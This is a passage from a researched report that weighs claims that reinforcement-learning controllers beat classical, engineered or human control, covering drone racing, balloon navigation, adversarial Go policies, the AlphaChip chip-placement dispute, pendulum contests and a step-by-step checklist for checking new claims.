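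The team also kept working on the winning network during the competition. M16 was a retrained version of M17, and according to ESA, the team adjusted the network between runs. Human pilots also adapt between heats, so this doesn't make the contest unfair. But anyone who wanted such a controller for a new track would probably need test flights and engineers.

In the next season, a crash decided the final between human and drone. In January 2026, TII Racing, a team from Abu Dhabi, had the fastest autonomous drone, with a best lap of 12.032 seconds against 12.832 for the Delft team. Its drone then raced the human champion Minchan Kim in a best-of-nine final. According to DroneDJ's *Humans vs. AI drones* (2026), the score reached four wins each, and Kim won the last heat when the drone clipped a gate and could not recover.

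Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* reports that Kim, the human pilot, often let the AI drone take an early lead, flew cleanly and benefited when it crashed. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, told the newspaper that a human can recover after a fall but their drone cannot. She also blamed failures on unfamiliar lighting and disturbances from a nearby drone. The team had trained with disturbances but discovered some problems only after the real flight.

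Kim's narrow win makes it hard to say that autonomous drones in general now race better than people. It doesn't refute the earlier result, because he faced a different drone in a different year. *On Your Own* (2026) reports that another system matched professional pilots both in a laboratory with external tracking and in a hall without it, so that system may also be close to human level.

### Flying against the controller it would replace

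A company deciding whether to install a learned policy needs to know if it performs better than the controller already in use. Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*. Loon, an Alphabet company, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. A balloon had to stay within 50 kilometres of a ground station, but it had no engine and could only rise or sink to find a wind blowing in a useful direction.

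Loon already had an engineered controller, StationSeeker, for keeping balloons within range. The researchers trained a policy in simulation on historical wind data. These data are too coarse to show the actual winds at every height, so they added random variations, much as drone researchers vary the physics. They then flew both controllers on real balloons over the Pacific Ocean in a 39-day experiment. The learned policy kept its balloons within range 79 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for StationSeeker.

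A gain of seven percentage points is less striking than a victory over a world champion, but it is more direct evidence of practical value. The experiment used the metric the company cared about, and the baseline was a controller that specialists had developed for daily use. The winds were real, so neither controller could benefit from simulator errors during the test. The policy also had to cope with weeks of changing weather rather than a 17-second run. The experiment did not measure how close either controller came to the best possible result, and StationSeeker might have improved with further tuning, but these limitations matter little to a company choosing between the two controllers as they stood.

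### A high average and the worst case

Even a long test on real hardware measures performance only under the conditions that occurred during the test. An opponent or an unlucky combination of events can produce conditions that almost never arise in random testing.

Go is the clearest example. By 2023, Go programs had been far stronger than the best humans for several years. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy trained solely to beat one of them, KataGo. The policy won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. It won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, rather than by playing Go well. KataGo did not detect the danger to the ring until it was too late. Human players learned the trick and could win with it unaided.

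Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tried three defences, including further training against such attacks (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). Some stopped the known attacks, but none stopped a newly trained attacker.

Physical control has the same weakness, at least in simulation. In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained attackers against simulated humanoid robots that had already learned simple contests, such as kicking a ball past a goalkeeper. The attacking goalkeeper often fell over and lay in a strange position instead of defending the goal, and the kicker lost control of its body. The kicker did better when the researchers hid the goalkeeper's position from it, so its failure came from seeing something unfamiliar rather than from being blocked.

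Like rare crashes, such failures are easy to miss in random testing, but an opponent who knows what triggers them can cause them in every game.

The best controller on average need not be the best in the worst case, as the boat example shows. Suppose an opponent replaces the boat's random pushes, which have an average squared strength of 1, with chosen pushes of the same average squared strength. Against the rule u = −kx, the most damaging choice is to push with strength 1 from the same side every time. The boat then settles 1/k from its line, and the cost per step is (1 + k²)/k².

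| Rule | Average cost, random pushes | Average cost, worst pushes |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0.618 | 1.618 | 3.618 |
| k = 1 | 2.000 | 2.000 |

The control rule that is optimal under random pushes incurs more than twice the penalty when the pushes are adversarial. Cancelling the whole deviation every time looks wasteful under random pushes but works much better than that rule under adversarial ones.

For a drone or a car, researchers can look for the worst case by training a second policy to choose the gusts, sensor errors or opponents' movements, within realistic limits. A failure found this way shows a real weakness in the controller, which researchers can replay and study. Finding no failure is much weaker evidence that the controller is robust, because a new attacker may still beat it, as happened with the Go defences.

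## What happened when published claims were re-examined?

This report has already described two re-examinations. Comparing the Atari scores with world records changed how impressive they looked, and a geometric controller overtook a learned policy on one of two simulated drones once both were tuned equally. The three re-examinations below have longer histories. In simulated walking, critics showed that the tests were easier than people had thought. In chip placement, the two sides still disagree. The third, a survey of 76 papers on fluid equations, is the only one that tried to measure how common inflated claims are.

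### Walking without a neural network

By 2017, RL researchers were testing most new algorithms on the same few simulated bodies, including a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a humanoid. The policies were neural networks with several layers, and many people credited the networks for the results. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, checked this by training a much simpler policy:

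command = W × state + b

Here W is a table of numbers and b is a fixed offset, so this is the boat's rule u = −kx with more variables. They also trained an "RBF" policy, which passes random mixtures of the measurements through a sine function and then applies a linear rule to the results. Training still used RL. Higher scores are better.

| Simulated body | Linear policy | RBF policy | Neural network |
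|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

With the random exploration used in training switched off, the RBF policy beat the network on five of the six bodies, and the linear policy was never more than 14 per cent behind. With exploration left on, the RBF policy led on only three. The networks' scores came from a public website, so the fair count is three if the networks were still exploring when they were scored.

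Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, kept the linear policy and replaced the training method with something close to trial and error in its plainest form:

1. Start with every number in W at zero.
2. Draw a random table δ of the same size. Run the policy once with a small multiple of δ added to W and once with it subtracted.
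3. Repeat this for several random tables, then move W towards the changes that earned more reward.

The update is

new W = W + α/(b·σ) × sum of (reward with δ added − reward with δ subtracted) × δ

where α sets the step size, b is the number of random tables used in the sum and σ is the standard deviation of their rewards. Mania and colleagues also rescaled the measurements to a common range and left out the random tables that had earned the least.

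They compared their scores with published results for the deep RL algorithms PPO and SAC. The deep RL figures are approximate because they come from graphs.

| Body, opponent and simulated steps | Random search | Deep RL |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO, 1 million | 3,047 | 2,300 |
| Half-cheetah, PPO, 1 million | 2,345 | 1,900 |
| Walker, PPO, 1 million | 894 | 3,500 |
| Hopper, SAC, 2 million | 3,306 | 3,000 |
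| Walker, SAC, 5 million | 4,205 | 3,500 |
| Half-cheetah, SAC, 10 million | 5,024 | 11,500 |
| Ant, SAC, 10 million | 2,072 | 2,500 |

Random search won four of these seven comparisons, but SAC scored more than twice as much on the half-cheetah, and PPO learned to walk much sooner. On the humanoid, random search found linear policies that scored over 11,500, the highest reward reported at the time. On a 48-processor machine, half of 100 random search runs reached a humanoid score of 6,000 within 21 minutes. TRPO, an older deep RL algorithm, took about a day to reach that score.

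Mania and colleagues' re-examination also had a weakness. They chose the settings for random search on the same three seeds they used for the comparison, so some of its success came from picking settings that suited those seeds. They then tested it on 100 new seeds, which was rare at the time, and it succeeded about 70 per cent of the time on most bodies but only 20 per cent on the walker.

The researchers also changed the training reward. The humanoid normally earns 5 points for every step on which it hasn't fallen, so it can collect almost 5,000 points by standing still for 1,000 steps. Random search kept finding policies that did this until they removed the bonus from training, though they kept it for scoring. Rajeswaran and colleagues had counted the humanoid task as learned at 5,280 points, not far above the score for standing still.

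Recht, who worked on the random-search study, later wrote that these tasks seem to reward exploiting the simulator's approximations more than learning a reasonable way to walk. The policies' behaviour supports this. Some humanoids hopped on one leg or walked backwards. The policies of Rajeswaran and colleagues fell after small pushes and couldn't get up, because every training run had started from nearly the same upright position and ended with a fall.

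When Rajeswaran and colleagues varied the walker's starting position, so that it also had to learn to stand up, the ranking of policies changed. An RBF policy with 500 sine features did best, followed by the neural network. The linear policy could get up and move forward, but its gait was less efficient. Its earlier good scores were partly due to an easy test, and a more flexible policy helped on the harder one.

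The controllers that language models wrote for the walker and humanoid in 2026 showed that the basic finding has held up. A high score on these bodies is therefore weak evidence that a task needs deep RL.

### Chip placement: the claim and the first objections

A computer chip contains large blocks called macros, which are mostly memories, and up to millions of small logic cells. Engineers must place the macros before they can place the cells and route the wires. Placing macros is a design task with no disturbances to correct, but Google researchers treated it as a sequence of decisions and used RL to train a policy that places one macro at a time.

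In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) reported that their method, which Google later named AlphaChip, took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human designers on all key metrics. They also reported that it beat RePlAce, an academic placement program, and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing, which dates from the 1980s, makes random changes to a layout, keeps the improvements and sometimes accepts a worse layout to escape a local optimum.

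The reward was the negative of a "proxy cost", calculated after the last macro was in place:

proxy cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Training uses quick, rescaled estimates. The real evaluation metrics, such as power and signal timing, are known only after commercial software finishes the layout, which takes too long to do for every training attempt.

A second group at Google gave annealing more kinds of moves and a better starting layout, and reported that it beat RL. Google declined to publish their paper. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, have since tested the RL method in two rounds (*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, 2023). In the first, annealing and human experts did better than Google's released code.

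In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, Markov (2024) combined the two sets of results into a broader critique. He argued that the original annealing baseline was handicapped, that Google had run RePlAce in a way its developers never intended, and that five private chip blocks were too few to support the claim. He also objected that the proxy cost contains no timing analysis, so an improvement in timing could be luck.

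### Google's reply and Nature's review

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the San Diego researchers had not run the published method:

- They had skipped pre-training. The original policy had practised on 20 other chip blocks for 48 hours. On one open-source processor, a policy without this practice needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in six.
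- They had used 26 programs to collect training experience instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16.
- They had stopped training too early on all four blocks for which they published full training curves.
- Their test chips used 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing processes, whereas Google's used processes below 7 nanometres, where wires become congested at lower densities.

Goldie and colleagues also described a May 2020 test on 20 blocks of Google's AI chips. Engineers ranked layouts without knowing where each came from, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. RL beat one commercial program by 13 to 4 with three ties, and another by 15 to 1 with four ties. It also produced the best layout more often than the human experts did. This is the most direct evidence for Google's claim, but the layouts are private, and software licences prevent Google from publishing full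 comparisons with the commercial programs.

Google has used 10 of the layouts in one generation of its AI chips, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. This is good evidence that the layouts work and that Google's engineers trust them, but it doesn't show that annealing would have done worse on the same blocks. Markov suggested that Google might be using an inferior in-house tool on unimportant blocks. Goldie and colleagues called this absurd, since the chips are a multi-billion-dollar project.

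Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Goldie and colleagues were defending their own work. They say Markov co-wrote the unpublished Google paper he cited as independent evidence, held a senior post at a company selling competing software, and disclosed neither. Markov also repeated fraud allegations from a lawsuit by a dismissed Google employee. Goldie and colleagues deny the allegations, and cite a court declaration that the employee told an investigator he had no evidence of fraud.

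In September 2023 the editors of Nature attached a note to the original paper, warning that its performance claims "have been called into question". After a second peer review they removed the note and, in September 2024, published an addendum by the authors. According to Goldie and colleagues, a Nature editor told them there was "little that actually needs correcting". Markov replied that the addendum left the main concerns unanswered and added results for only one more private block. The commentary that introduced the paper in Nature has been retracted by its author.

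Google released a pre-trained version of the policy with the addendum, as Google DeepMind announced in *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*. That made it possible to test the most important part of Google's reply.

### The rerun with pre-training

Cheng and colleagues published their second round in a peer-reviewed journal, which accepted it in December 2025. They started from Google's pre-trained policy, raised the number of experience collectors from 26 to 256, trained for twice as long as Google's instructions suggested and added 7-nanometre designs. They also improved the annealing baseline by running 80 searches in parallel and replacing them all with copies of the best eight after each tenth of the run.

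One re-examination compared annealing with the pre-trained AlphaChip on three designs in three manufacturing processes. Annealing had a lower proxy cost in six of the nine cases and shorter wires in seven. AlphaChip had a lower proxy cost in the other three cases, which were all versions of the largest design. It also had better timing in five cases according to the published table, or six according to the text.

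The four-core BlackParrot processor in the 45-nanometre process shows how much the choice of metric matters. Lower is better in every column. "Lateness" is the total time by which signals arrive late, and the last column counts one graphics processor as ten ordinary processors.

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire length (m) | Lateness (ns) | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
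| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 868 | 0.3 |
| Commercial program | 1.024 | 23.1 | 356 | 2.6 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | 322 | not applicable |

Annealing achieved the best proxy cost with a twenty-fourth of AlphaChip's computation, but its finished layout had the worst timing. The human layout had the best timing despite having the worst proxy cost, so proxy cost alone would have made both algorithms look far better than people at this task. AlphaChip did better on a smaller design, the Ariane processor at 7 nanometres, where its wires were 14 per cent shorter than the human experts'.

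Proxy cost was weakly correlated with the final results on Ariane as well as BlackParrot. Cheng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between proxy cost and the final metrics (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) across 30 layouts of the 7-nanometre Ariane. It was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and below 0.1 for timing. Goldie and colleagues had objected to an earlier version of this test because it included only layouts with a low proxy cost. The objection still has some merit, since leaving out bad layouts tends to weaken a correlation. But designers choose among good layouts, and among those the proxy was a poor guide to timing.

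Timing also varied a lot by chance. On the 7-nanometre Ariane, total lateness ranged from 37 to 141 nanoseconds across ten annealing runs with different seeds, and from 60 to 355 across nine AlphaChip runs without pre-training. One run of each method is therefore not enough to tell which has better timing. The proxy cost varied much less. It averaged 0.926 for annealing and 0.949 for AlphaChip, with a standard deviation of 0.010 for both, so annealing's lead on that measure was not due to chance.

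Some of Google's objections were right. Pre-training lowered AlphaChip's proxy cost on BlackParrot by 8 to 13 per cent, depending on the process, so leaving it out had made the method look worse than it was. On an enlarged version of Ariane with 532 macros, training from scratch failed, while the pre-trained policy reached a cost of 0.707. Annealing still did slightly better, at 0.693, and took 10 hours instead of 189.

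One of the critics' findings was also not confirmed when they tested it again. In their first round, Cheng and colleagues found that AlphaChip's wires were up to 10 per cent shorter when its preparation used cell positions from commercial software. Markov thought Google had made a serious omission by not mentioning this step. In the second round, with newer code, longer training and a different process, removing those positions made little difference. Goldie and colleagues had already reported the same result from their own test.

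The rerun doesn't match the original exactly. It used half as many collectors and graphics processors, although Cheng and colleagues cite Google research finding that more collectors speed up training without improving the final layout. They also left out a newer cell-placement program that Google now recommends, because they wanted to test the 2021 claim. Nobody outside Google can rerun the original experiment, because its chip blocks are still private.

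There is fairly strong evidence that AlphaChip did not beat the best existing methods on the public designs. The claim that it beat Google's own engineers on Google's own chips may be true, but the evidence for it comes from Google. Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside reproduction as of November 2025. Research on the approach continues. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for needing too many training attempts and proposes learning the reward from human experts' layouts instead of fixing a formula in advance.

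### Seventy-six claims about fluid equations

Individual disputes can't show how often claims are inflated. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) tried to measure how often this happens in a neighbouring field, where researchers train neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods. Of the 82 papers they found that compared speeds, 76 claimed that machine learning was faster.

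They judged each win by two rules. First, the two methods had to have equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard solver can run much faster if it is allowed to be less accurate, so beating a very precise solver with a rough neural network is little evidence that the network is faster. Second, the standard method had to be efficient for that equation.

Of the 76 papers, 60 (79 per cent) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful and 14 passed. McGreivy and Hakim gave papers the benefit of the doubt, but they made the judgments themselves, and other experts might disagree about which solver counts as efficient.

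They also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. Five of them came out as follows:

| Equation | Published result for machine learning | Against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Incompressible flow, first paper | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Incompressible flow, second paper | 80 times faster | slightly slower |
| Advection (a substance carried along by a flow) | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
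| Burgers' equation (a simple model of shock waves) | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation (used to find pressure) | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

Machine learning lost seven of the ten comparisons and kept a much smaller advantage in the other three. Two solvers were still seven times faster, which could be very useful. A third needed two to four times fewer unknowns than the standard method, instead of four to eight times fewer.

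McGreivy and Hakim's survey covered solving equations to predict how a fluid will move. It explicitly excluded control problems, so the 79 per cent figure can't be applied to learned policies, although errors may arise in the same way there.

### How honest researchers get inflated results

Researchers often tune their own method more than its opponent, as in the drone papers discussed earlier. McGreivy and Hakim blame this partly on machine-learning researchers' limited knowledge of numerical methods, and partly on numerical analysts, who publish few benchmarks showing which solver is fastest. The chip dispute shows how much a baseline can be improved. Google's challenge to their results gave Cheng and colleagues a reason to improve their own annealing program, and they lowered its proxy cost by up to 26 per cent with a quarter of the processors. Critics can tune unequally too, since Cheng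 and colleagues made no similar effort to improve AlphaChip and mostly kept its default settings.

Unpublished failures add to the bias. Suppose many teams compare a learned policy with a controller that is exactly as good, and their measurement errors follow a bell curve. Half the teams will see a win by chance. If only those teams publish, the average published win will be 0.8 standard errors, even if every team is honest and although the true difference is zero.

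McGreivy and Hakim found signs that papers tend to leave out bad results. In a random sample of 232 abstracts that reported good or bad results, 220 mentioned only good ones, 12 mentioned both and none mentioned only bad ones. They also looked at 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, a type of solver that researchers generally know to be slower than standard methods. Only seven of the 60 compared the solver's speed or use of computing resources with that of a standard method anywhere in the paper. Of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform a standard method, 61 put the comparison in the abstract.

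Some abstracts also omit the conditions under which a result holds. In three of the 76 papers, the abstract reported a comparison with a weak baseline, while the body or appendix reported one with a stronger baseline. Critics' abstracts can have the same fault. The abstract of Mania and colleagues' paper says random search matches the best methods on the walking tasks, but doesn't mention that PPO scored almost four times as high on the walker after a million steps.

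### Why these cases don't give a rate for control

Some advantages of learned policies held up when re-examined. SAC kept its large lead over random search on the half-cheetah task, and a learned policy still flew a plain simulated quadrotor better than a carefully tuned geometric controller. The claims that failed do not show that a typical claim of superhuman control is false.

The failure rate among re-examined claims is a poor estimate of the share of all published claims that are inflated, because people don't choose claims to re-examine at random. They tend to pick famous or suspicious-looking ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 published claims are inflated, and critics retest half of the inflated claims but only one in 50 of the sound ones. They will retest 50 inflated claims and 18 sound ones, so 74 per cent of the retests will fail even though only 10 per cent of the claims were inflated.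 The failure rate could also be too low, since many claims rest on private simulators or hardware that no critic can get.

The problems differed from case to case. In simulated walking, the published scores were real, but they didn't show that the task needed a neural network. In chip placement, the dispute is mostly about baselines and a proxy metric. To estimate how often claims about control tasks hold up, someone would have to list the published claims, draw a random sample and rerun each one against a baseline tuned by a specialist, with the rules for success fixed in advance.

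## How should a new claim be checked, step by step?

A reader can test most claims with far less work than the years-long chip-placement dispute has taken. The ten steps below begin with those that need only the paper and end with those that may need a real machine. Failing a step usually means that the evidence supports only a narrower claim, and rarely proves that the original claim is false.

### With only the paper

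1. Restate the claim in full. Write down the task, metric, opponent, information, compute, test conditions and margin. If the paper and its appendices leave one out, nobody can yet say how strong the claim is.
2. Compare the objective with the metric, for both sides. If only the policy optimised something close to the metric, its win may come from the better objective, as it seems to have done in drone racing. Also look for costs that the metric leaves out, such as wear.
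3. Check information and actuator limits. List every measurement each side received, including the upcoming path, along with its delay, command rate and limits on force. If the policy had more of anything, the margin includes the value of that advantage.

### With the code

4. Retune the baseline on the metric, over wide ranges, until more trials stop helping. Add any standard part it lacks, such as an integral term. If it then wins, the original result was a win over one poor set of gains.
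5. Vary the compute. Give the baseline a longer horizon and more solving time, well past the deadline, and train the policy until its score stops rising. If the baseline catches up, the policy's advantage came from the deadline.
6. Bound the optimum. The equations in the paper are sometimes enough for a rough limit, even without code. A score better than a valid limit points to a leak or a scoring error. If the limit is far from the policy's score, the evidence doesn't support "near-optimal".
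7. Repeat over new seeds if the claim is about a training method, and over fresh trials if it is about one policy. If the margin shrinks, selection had inflated it.
8. Audit the simulator with smaller time steps, an energy count and a second physics engine. If the score collapses, the claim holds only for the original program.

### With hardware, if the claim is about a real machine

9. Test changed conditions, such as a heavier load, a longer delay or a new course. Simulation is enough for a claim about simulation. If the policy fails, the claim has to name the conditions under which it works.
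10. Seek an independent rerun. Look for a published one first, then check whether the code, trained policy and test cases are available. If outsiders can't rerun the work, the result rests on its authors' word, as with Google's private chip blocks.

### An 80 per cent improvement over MPC

Li and Lee (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning-Augmented Model Predictive Control*, reported that their method, GP-RL-MPC, reduced squared tracking error by an average of 80.5 per cent compared with MPC. The method keeps the MPC controller and learns its terminal cost. It runs the controller in simulation and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, to the costs that follow each state. The terminal cost is the model's prediction plus three times its uncertainty. The method repeats these steps with the improved controller and keeps each new version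 only if its error has not risen.

The test system is a simulated chemical reactor in which substance A turns into product B, which then turns into C. Every 18 seconds, the controller adjusts the flow through the reactor to keep the concentration of B at a target that changes every hour.

Li and Lee tested both controllers with the same three-step horizon, model, cost per step, constraints, starting states, targets and disturbances. The squared error fell by 77 to 86 per cent across five seeds, and a t interval for the average reduction runs from 76 to 85 per cent, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Squaring makes the gain look larger; the typical error fell by about 56 per cent, from 0.049 to 0.021 moles per litre.

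The main weakness is that the baseline had a terminal cost of zero. Its objective counted only the present error and the errors one and two steps ahead. A linear approximation of the reactor, using the paper's constants, shows how much this leaves out. When the flow increases, the concentration of B first dips because the extra flow washes product out, then rises as more A arrives. The table shows how much of the eventual change has happened by the time of the last error each horizon counts.

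| Horizon (steps) | Share of the eventual change |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 96% |

The baseline's objective includes the full penalty for changing the flow but only a small part of the benefit. By the same approximation, the baseline corrects only 0.9 per cent of a lasting error at each step. Its slow response is therefore largely due to the set-up, as was the case with the boat controller that never steered because its horizon was too short.

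Retuning the baseline might help as much as learning. The metric excludes changes in flow, but both controllers' objectives penalise them. If that penalty were a tenth as large, the baseline would correct about 8.5 per cent of a lasting error per step, even with the same three-step horizon and no terminal cost. The learned controller might also improve with a smaller penalty, so a fair test would retune both.

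We can also calculate a lower bound on the error. Each random disturbance to the concentration arrives after the controller has set the flow, so no controller can prevent its effect on the next measurement. Even at the flow rate that weakens this effect most, the disturbances add at least 0.047 to the total squared error over a 1,000-step run. The baseline's total squared error averaged 2.40 and the learned controller's averaged 0.45. The learned controller achieved at least 83 per cent of the possible improvement over this baseline, but its error could still be almost ten times the minimum. The true minimum is probably well above 0.047, because this bound ignores the changes of target.

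The paper and its appendices report none of the following runs, which would show what the learning added:

- **The same MPC with horizons of 5, 10 and 20 steps**, along with the time per decision. If a longer horizon brings the error down to about 0.45, the learned terminal cost saves computation but doesn't improve control. Computation is unlikely to matter much on this reactor, because 18 seconds is a long time to solve a problem with one command and three state variables.
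- **Three-step MPC with a standard terminal cost.** Engineers can linearise the reactor around each target and solve the many-variable version of the equation that gave 1.618 for the boat. If this controller does as well, the task did not need a learned cost.
- **Fresh trials.** Each score averages five simulated runs, but all five follow the same schedule of targets, with only four changes. The final scores also come from the disturbances that Li and Lee used to train the controllers and choose between them. New schedules would therefore be more useful than extra runs on the old ones. They would probably change the result only slightly, since choosing among a handful of versions can't produce a reduction of 80 per cent.

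The evidence so far supports the claim that, on this simulated reactor, a learned terminal cost greatly improves a three-step MPC controller that had none. It doesn't support the broader claim that RL beats MPC by 80 per cent. Li and Lee's own claim is close to the narrower one, since their abstract specifies "an otherwise matched baseline MPC".

### Testing everyone on the same pendulum

Checking papers one at a time is slow, and the critic has to guess how a specialist would have tuned the baseline. In a shared test, the organisers fix the task, metric and limits in advance, and the specialists on each side tune their own controllers.

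The AI Olympics with RealAIGym is a series of contests organised by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and partners. Teams must swing up a hanging double pendulum and balance it upright using a motor at only one of its two joints. The motor is at the shoulder in the "pendubot" version and at the elbow in the harder "acrobot" version.

Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues describe the first contest, held in 2023, in *Reinforcement Learning for Athletic Intelligence*. In simulation, a performance score measured whether the swing-up succeeded and how fast, smooth and efficient it was. A robustness score measured how well the controller coped with a wrong model, noise and delay. The best teams then had up to 20 hours of remote access to a real pendulum, followed by ten scored runs.

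The organisers' baseline was an optimal-control method that follows a precomputed trajectory. MC-PILCO, an RL method that learns a model from data, beat it in simulation on both systems. On the real systems, MC-PILCO scored slightly lower than the baseline on the acrobot (0.817 to 0.821) but much higher on the pendubot (0.839 to 0.547). Another RL policy, trained only in simulation, also beat the baseline on the simulated acrobot but never swung up the real one.

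All four finalists in the 2024 contest used RL, so it could not compare RL with optimal control. It did show how badly a simulator can rank policies. These are the acrobot results from Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence*:

| Policy | Simulated performance | Simulated robustness | Hardware score | Real swing-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
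| HistorySAC | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 1 of 10 |
| AR-EAPO | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 8 of 10 |
| EvolSAC | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| MC-PILCO | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 10 of 10 |

MC-PILCO won on hardware after coming last in simulation on both scores. It had retrained on data from the real pendulum, while the other three learned in simulation. HistorySAC and EvolSAC did poorly on hardware despite good simulated robustness scores, because those scores cover only the kinds of error that the organisers simulated. EvolSAC's result is also partly due to its team being unable to attend the event and adjust it.

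In 2025 MPC competed directly with the two winning RL methods from the year before. The score was the share of a 60-second run that the pendulum spent upright, with large random disturbances along the way. DFKI's *ICRA 2025 Acrobot Simulation Results* and DFKI's *ICRA 2025 Acrobot Real System Results* give these scores:

| Controller | Simulation | Hardware, average |
|---|---|---|
| MPC | 0.630 | 0.755 |
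| AR-EAPO (RL) | 0.658 | 0.616 |
| MC-PILCO (RL) | 0.307 | 0.566 |
| VIMPPI (sampling-based MPC) | 0.648 | 0.364 |

The same MPC team won the pendubot track (DFKI's *3rd AI Olympics with RealAIGym at ICRA 2025*, 2025) after again placing third in simulation, behind VIMPPI and AR-EAPO (DFKI's *ICRA 2025 Pendubot Simulation Results*). Simulator errors alone don't explain the change in order, because the real pendulum had different properties from the simulated one, the teams could retune or retrain between the simulated and real rounds, and the simulated ranking came from a single random seed.

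The rules of the August 2026 contest, set out in DFKI's *Benchmarking Global Swing-Up Policies on CloudPendulum Hardware* (2026), cover several of the ten steps. The contest dropped the simulation stage. Teams submitted their final code, and the organisers ran it four times on each of four pendulums, with undisclosed disturbances. Both finalists used MPC. A team from the University of Patras won both tracks, according to LAR's *Our lab wins both tracks of the 4th AI Olympics with RealAIGym* (2026), but neither announcement gives the scores.

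The winning controller had a simple, hand-written terminal cost, which Li and Lee's baseline lacked. In *Real-Time Nonlinear MPC via Sequential Quadratic Programming*, Karydakis and Chatzilygeroudis (2026) describe their own tests before the final. The controller swung up both pendulums in all ten undisturbed runs, but succeeded in only seven of ten on the acrobot when they disturbed it. To offset friction, they also used a small torque on the acrobot's undriven joint, which the final rules discouraged.

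Two years of MPC wins are good evidence that a learned policy has to beat a serious MPC controller on this task. They don't show that MPC is better in general, because few teams entered and the rules changed each year. In 2026 teams had limited time on the hardware and were given no model of it, which may have put off teams whose policies need a lot of training. DFKI's list of common questions includes the complaint that counting tuning time favours model-based methods.

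### Four RL methods and one classical baseline

A comparison on one pendulum can't show where RL is worth using. *Deep reinforcement learning in applied control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, University of Hertfordshire, 2026) compared four RL methods with a classical controller on four systems. The classical controller, LQI, adds an integral of the error to the LQR described earlier. The RL methods used the negative of LQI's cost as their reward, received the same measurements as LQI, and all trained for the same number of steps. The table gives the integral of squared error, so lower is better.

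| System | LQI | Best RL method |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor, simulated | 2.00 | 1.00 (PPO) |
| Two masses joined by a spring, simulated | 6.04 | 7.13 (PPO) |
| Heading of an underwater vehicle, simulated | 15.2 | 1.7 (TD3) |
| Height of a small drone, simulated | 0.83 | 1.18 (DDPG) |
| Height of a small drone, real | 1.60 | 1.80 (TD3) |

The comparison also included overshoot, control effort and stability margins, and no method was best on all of them. On the real drone, for example, TD3 overshot less than LQI and used less control effort. Agyei and colleagues conclude that RL did not significantly outperform simple state feedback with integral action on standard regulation tasks, but that it is promising for problems where classical methods struggle.

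Even this framework omits some of the ten steps. Agyei and colleagues used the same LQI weights on every system to avoid favouring the baseline, and they acknowledge that these weights may not be the best for each one. On the underwater vehicle, TD3's peak rudder command was more than five times LQI's, so different weights would probably have made LQI faster. LQI also became unstable when the rudder hit its limits and the vehicle had dynamics missing from the model, while all four RL policies stayed stable. Part of the cause was windup, in which the integral keeps growing while the rudder can't turn any further. There are standard remedies for windup, but the paper doesn't report testing LQI with one.

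Each RL score is the best of five seeds, which favours RL. The same number of training steps also required different amounts of computation. On the underwater vehicle, TD-MPC2 trained for 57 minutes and PPO for four.

The reactor result also shows why the objective and metric need separate checks. For a linear system without limits on the command, LQI in theory achieves the lowest possible value of the cost that all five methods shared. PPO's lower squared error on the reactor therefore suggests that it traded error against effort differently, not that it optimised the shared cost better.

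### Matching the wording to the evidence

Each sentence in the table assumes that the result has passed the steps that apply to it.

| Evidence | Strongest sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| One policy beats one controller, of unknown tuning, in fresh simulated trials | "This policy beat this controller in this simulator." |
| Many training seeds give the same result, and the interval around the margin excludes zero | "Policies trained this way beat this controller on average in this simulator." |
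| A specialist tuned the baseline until it stopped improving, with the same information and limits | "They beat a well-tuned controller of this type on this simulated task, within this deadline." |
| The baseline still loses with as much computing time as it can use | "They beat it even without a deadline." |
| The policy's cost is 2 per cent above a valid lower limit | "The policy is within 2 per cent of the best possible on this model." |
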